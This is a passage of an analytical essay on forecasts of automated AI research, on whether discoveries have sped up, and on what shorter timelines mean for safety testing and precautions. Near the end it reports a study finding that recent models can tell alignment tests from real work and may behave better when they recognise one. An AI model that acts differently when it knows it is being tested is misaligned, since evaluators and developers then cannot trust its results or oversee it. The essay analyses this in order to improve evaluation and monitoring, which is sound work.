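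Past forecasting errors are still a reason to take the revisions seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

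*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. Yet by November, Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the same scenario. Progress may have sped up sharply between the two assessments, or METR's estimate may be too high. The scenario may also have been right about how much AI would help with research but wrong about how quickly that help would show up in other measures.

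### Have discoveries sped up?

Public output can be used to partly check the claim that AI has made research much faster, since discoveries should then be appearing more often. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected all the data its researchers could find on discoveries over time and looked for changes in the slope. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, where output is harder to measure, and no dramatic change in optimisations, such as faster algorithms.

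Of these areas, optimisation is the closest to AI R&D, so the lack of a clear change there is mild evidence against a large speed-up. The study covers only public discoveries, which weakens this evidence. People who find a vulnerability often report it so that others can fix it, and mathematicians publish their proofs, but an AI company that finds a better way to train models has good reason to keep it private. METR thinks it quite plausible that companies are making discoveries they don't disclose.

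A moderate effect would also be hard to detect. In a field that produces 40 results a year, chance alone makes the count vary by about six from year to year, so even if AI added ten results, a rise of 25%, a single year's count would barely stand out. The study is more than three months old, and its finding on mathematics in particular is probably out of date.

If automation is near, public optimisation records should soon start to fall faster, even if companies hide their best work, because anyone can use public models to try to beat them. If they don't, forecasters will have to explain why AI speeds up this kind of work so much more inside companies than outside.

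### Why new data may not settle the argument

The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues described in January 2026 doubted that new data would settle whether progress will accelerate or level off, and the reaction to this year's evidence supports their doubt. People who think research consists mostly of tasks that agents will learn one after another can see a doubled pace as the start of a steep curve, while people who think it depends on a few scarce skills can see agents finishing the easy engineering and leaving the hard part to humans. Both groups expected progress to speed up in 2026, so the speedup gives neither much reason to change its view.

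Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In AISI's primer, AI can keep accelerating its own development while people remain involved. Someone who expects this in 2027 and someone who expects research without people in the 2030s may agree about almost everything that happens between those dates. In February 2026, for example, a simple model in one of METR's notes predicted 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032. That is a different milestone from a superhuman AI researcher, and the prediction predates most of this year's evidence.

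The two sides make different predictions about 2027. If the feedback is strong, a company's progress should keep speeding up even when its staff and chips grow no faster than before. If a few human skills hold research back, agents should keep improving at graded tasks but improve slowly at tasks that need judgement, such as designing a useful evaluation. Governments could learn more by having one evaluator measure both the pace of progress and agents' performance on these tasks at several companies every few months than by adding another benchmark that agents will soon complete.

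### What a shorter timeline would change for safety testing

A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks per model, and its study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, they improved as much during those eleven weeks as they once did in five months. A yearly review would miss several generations of models. New tests take even longer to build than to run, especially when people have to spend weeks on each task to provide a human baseline.

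Testing a model just before public release may be too late. A company can use a new model for its own research long before anyone else has access to it, and if the model speeds up AI development, the speedup begins then. Evaluators concerned about automated research would therefore need access when internal use begins. Rules based on a model's time horizon are also hard to apply, because the measurement becomes unreliable just as models reach the task lengths that would matter most.

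Test results are getting harder to trust. In November 2026, METR published a study of 19 tests of models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and 36 tests of their capabilities. Recent models can increasingly distinguish the two kinds, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than it would in real work. If developers have only a year to find better methods, they may have to rely more on monitoring what agents do in actual use. This monitoring takes reviewers' time, and agents are producing more work than ever.

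How much a government or company should do depends on the cost of acting as well as on the date. A precaution is worth taking when

chance that automation is near > cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

If the burden of a precaution is a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, a 5% chance of that loss is enough to justify it. Giving evaluators access may be one such precaution, and the case for these was already strong before November. A precaution whose burden is half the loss needs a 50% chance. A forecast that moves from 10% to 40% therefore matters most for precautions between these two.

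Lifland and colleagues want to go further, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. A loss that large would justify even an expensive pause at a fairly low probability. People who share their timeline but expect alignment to be easier would require a higher probability.
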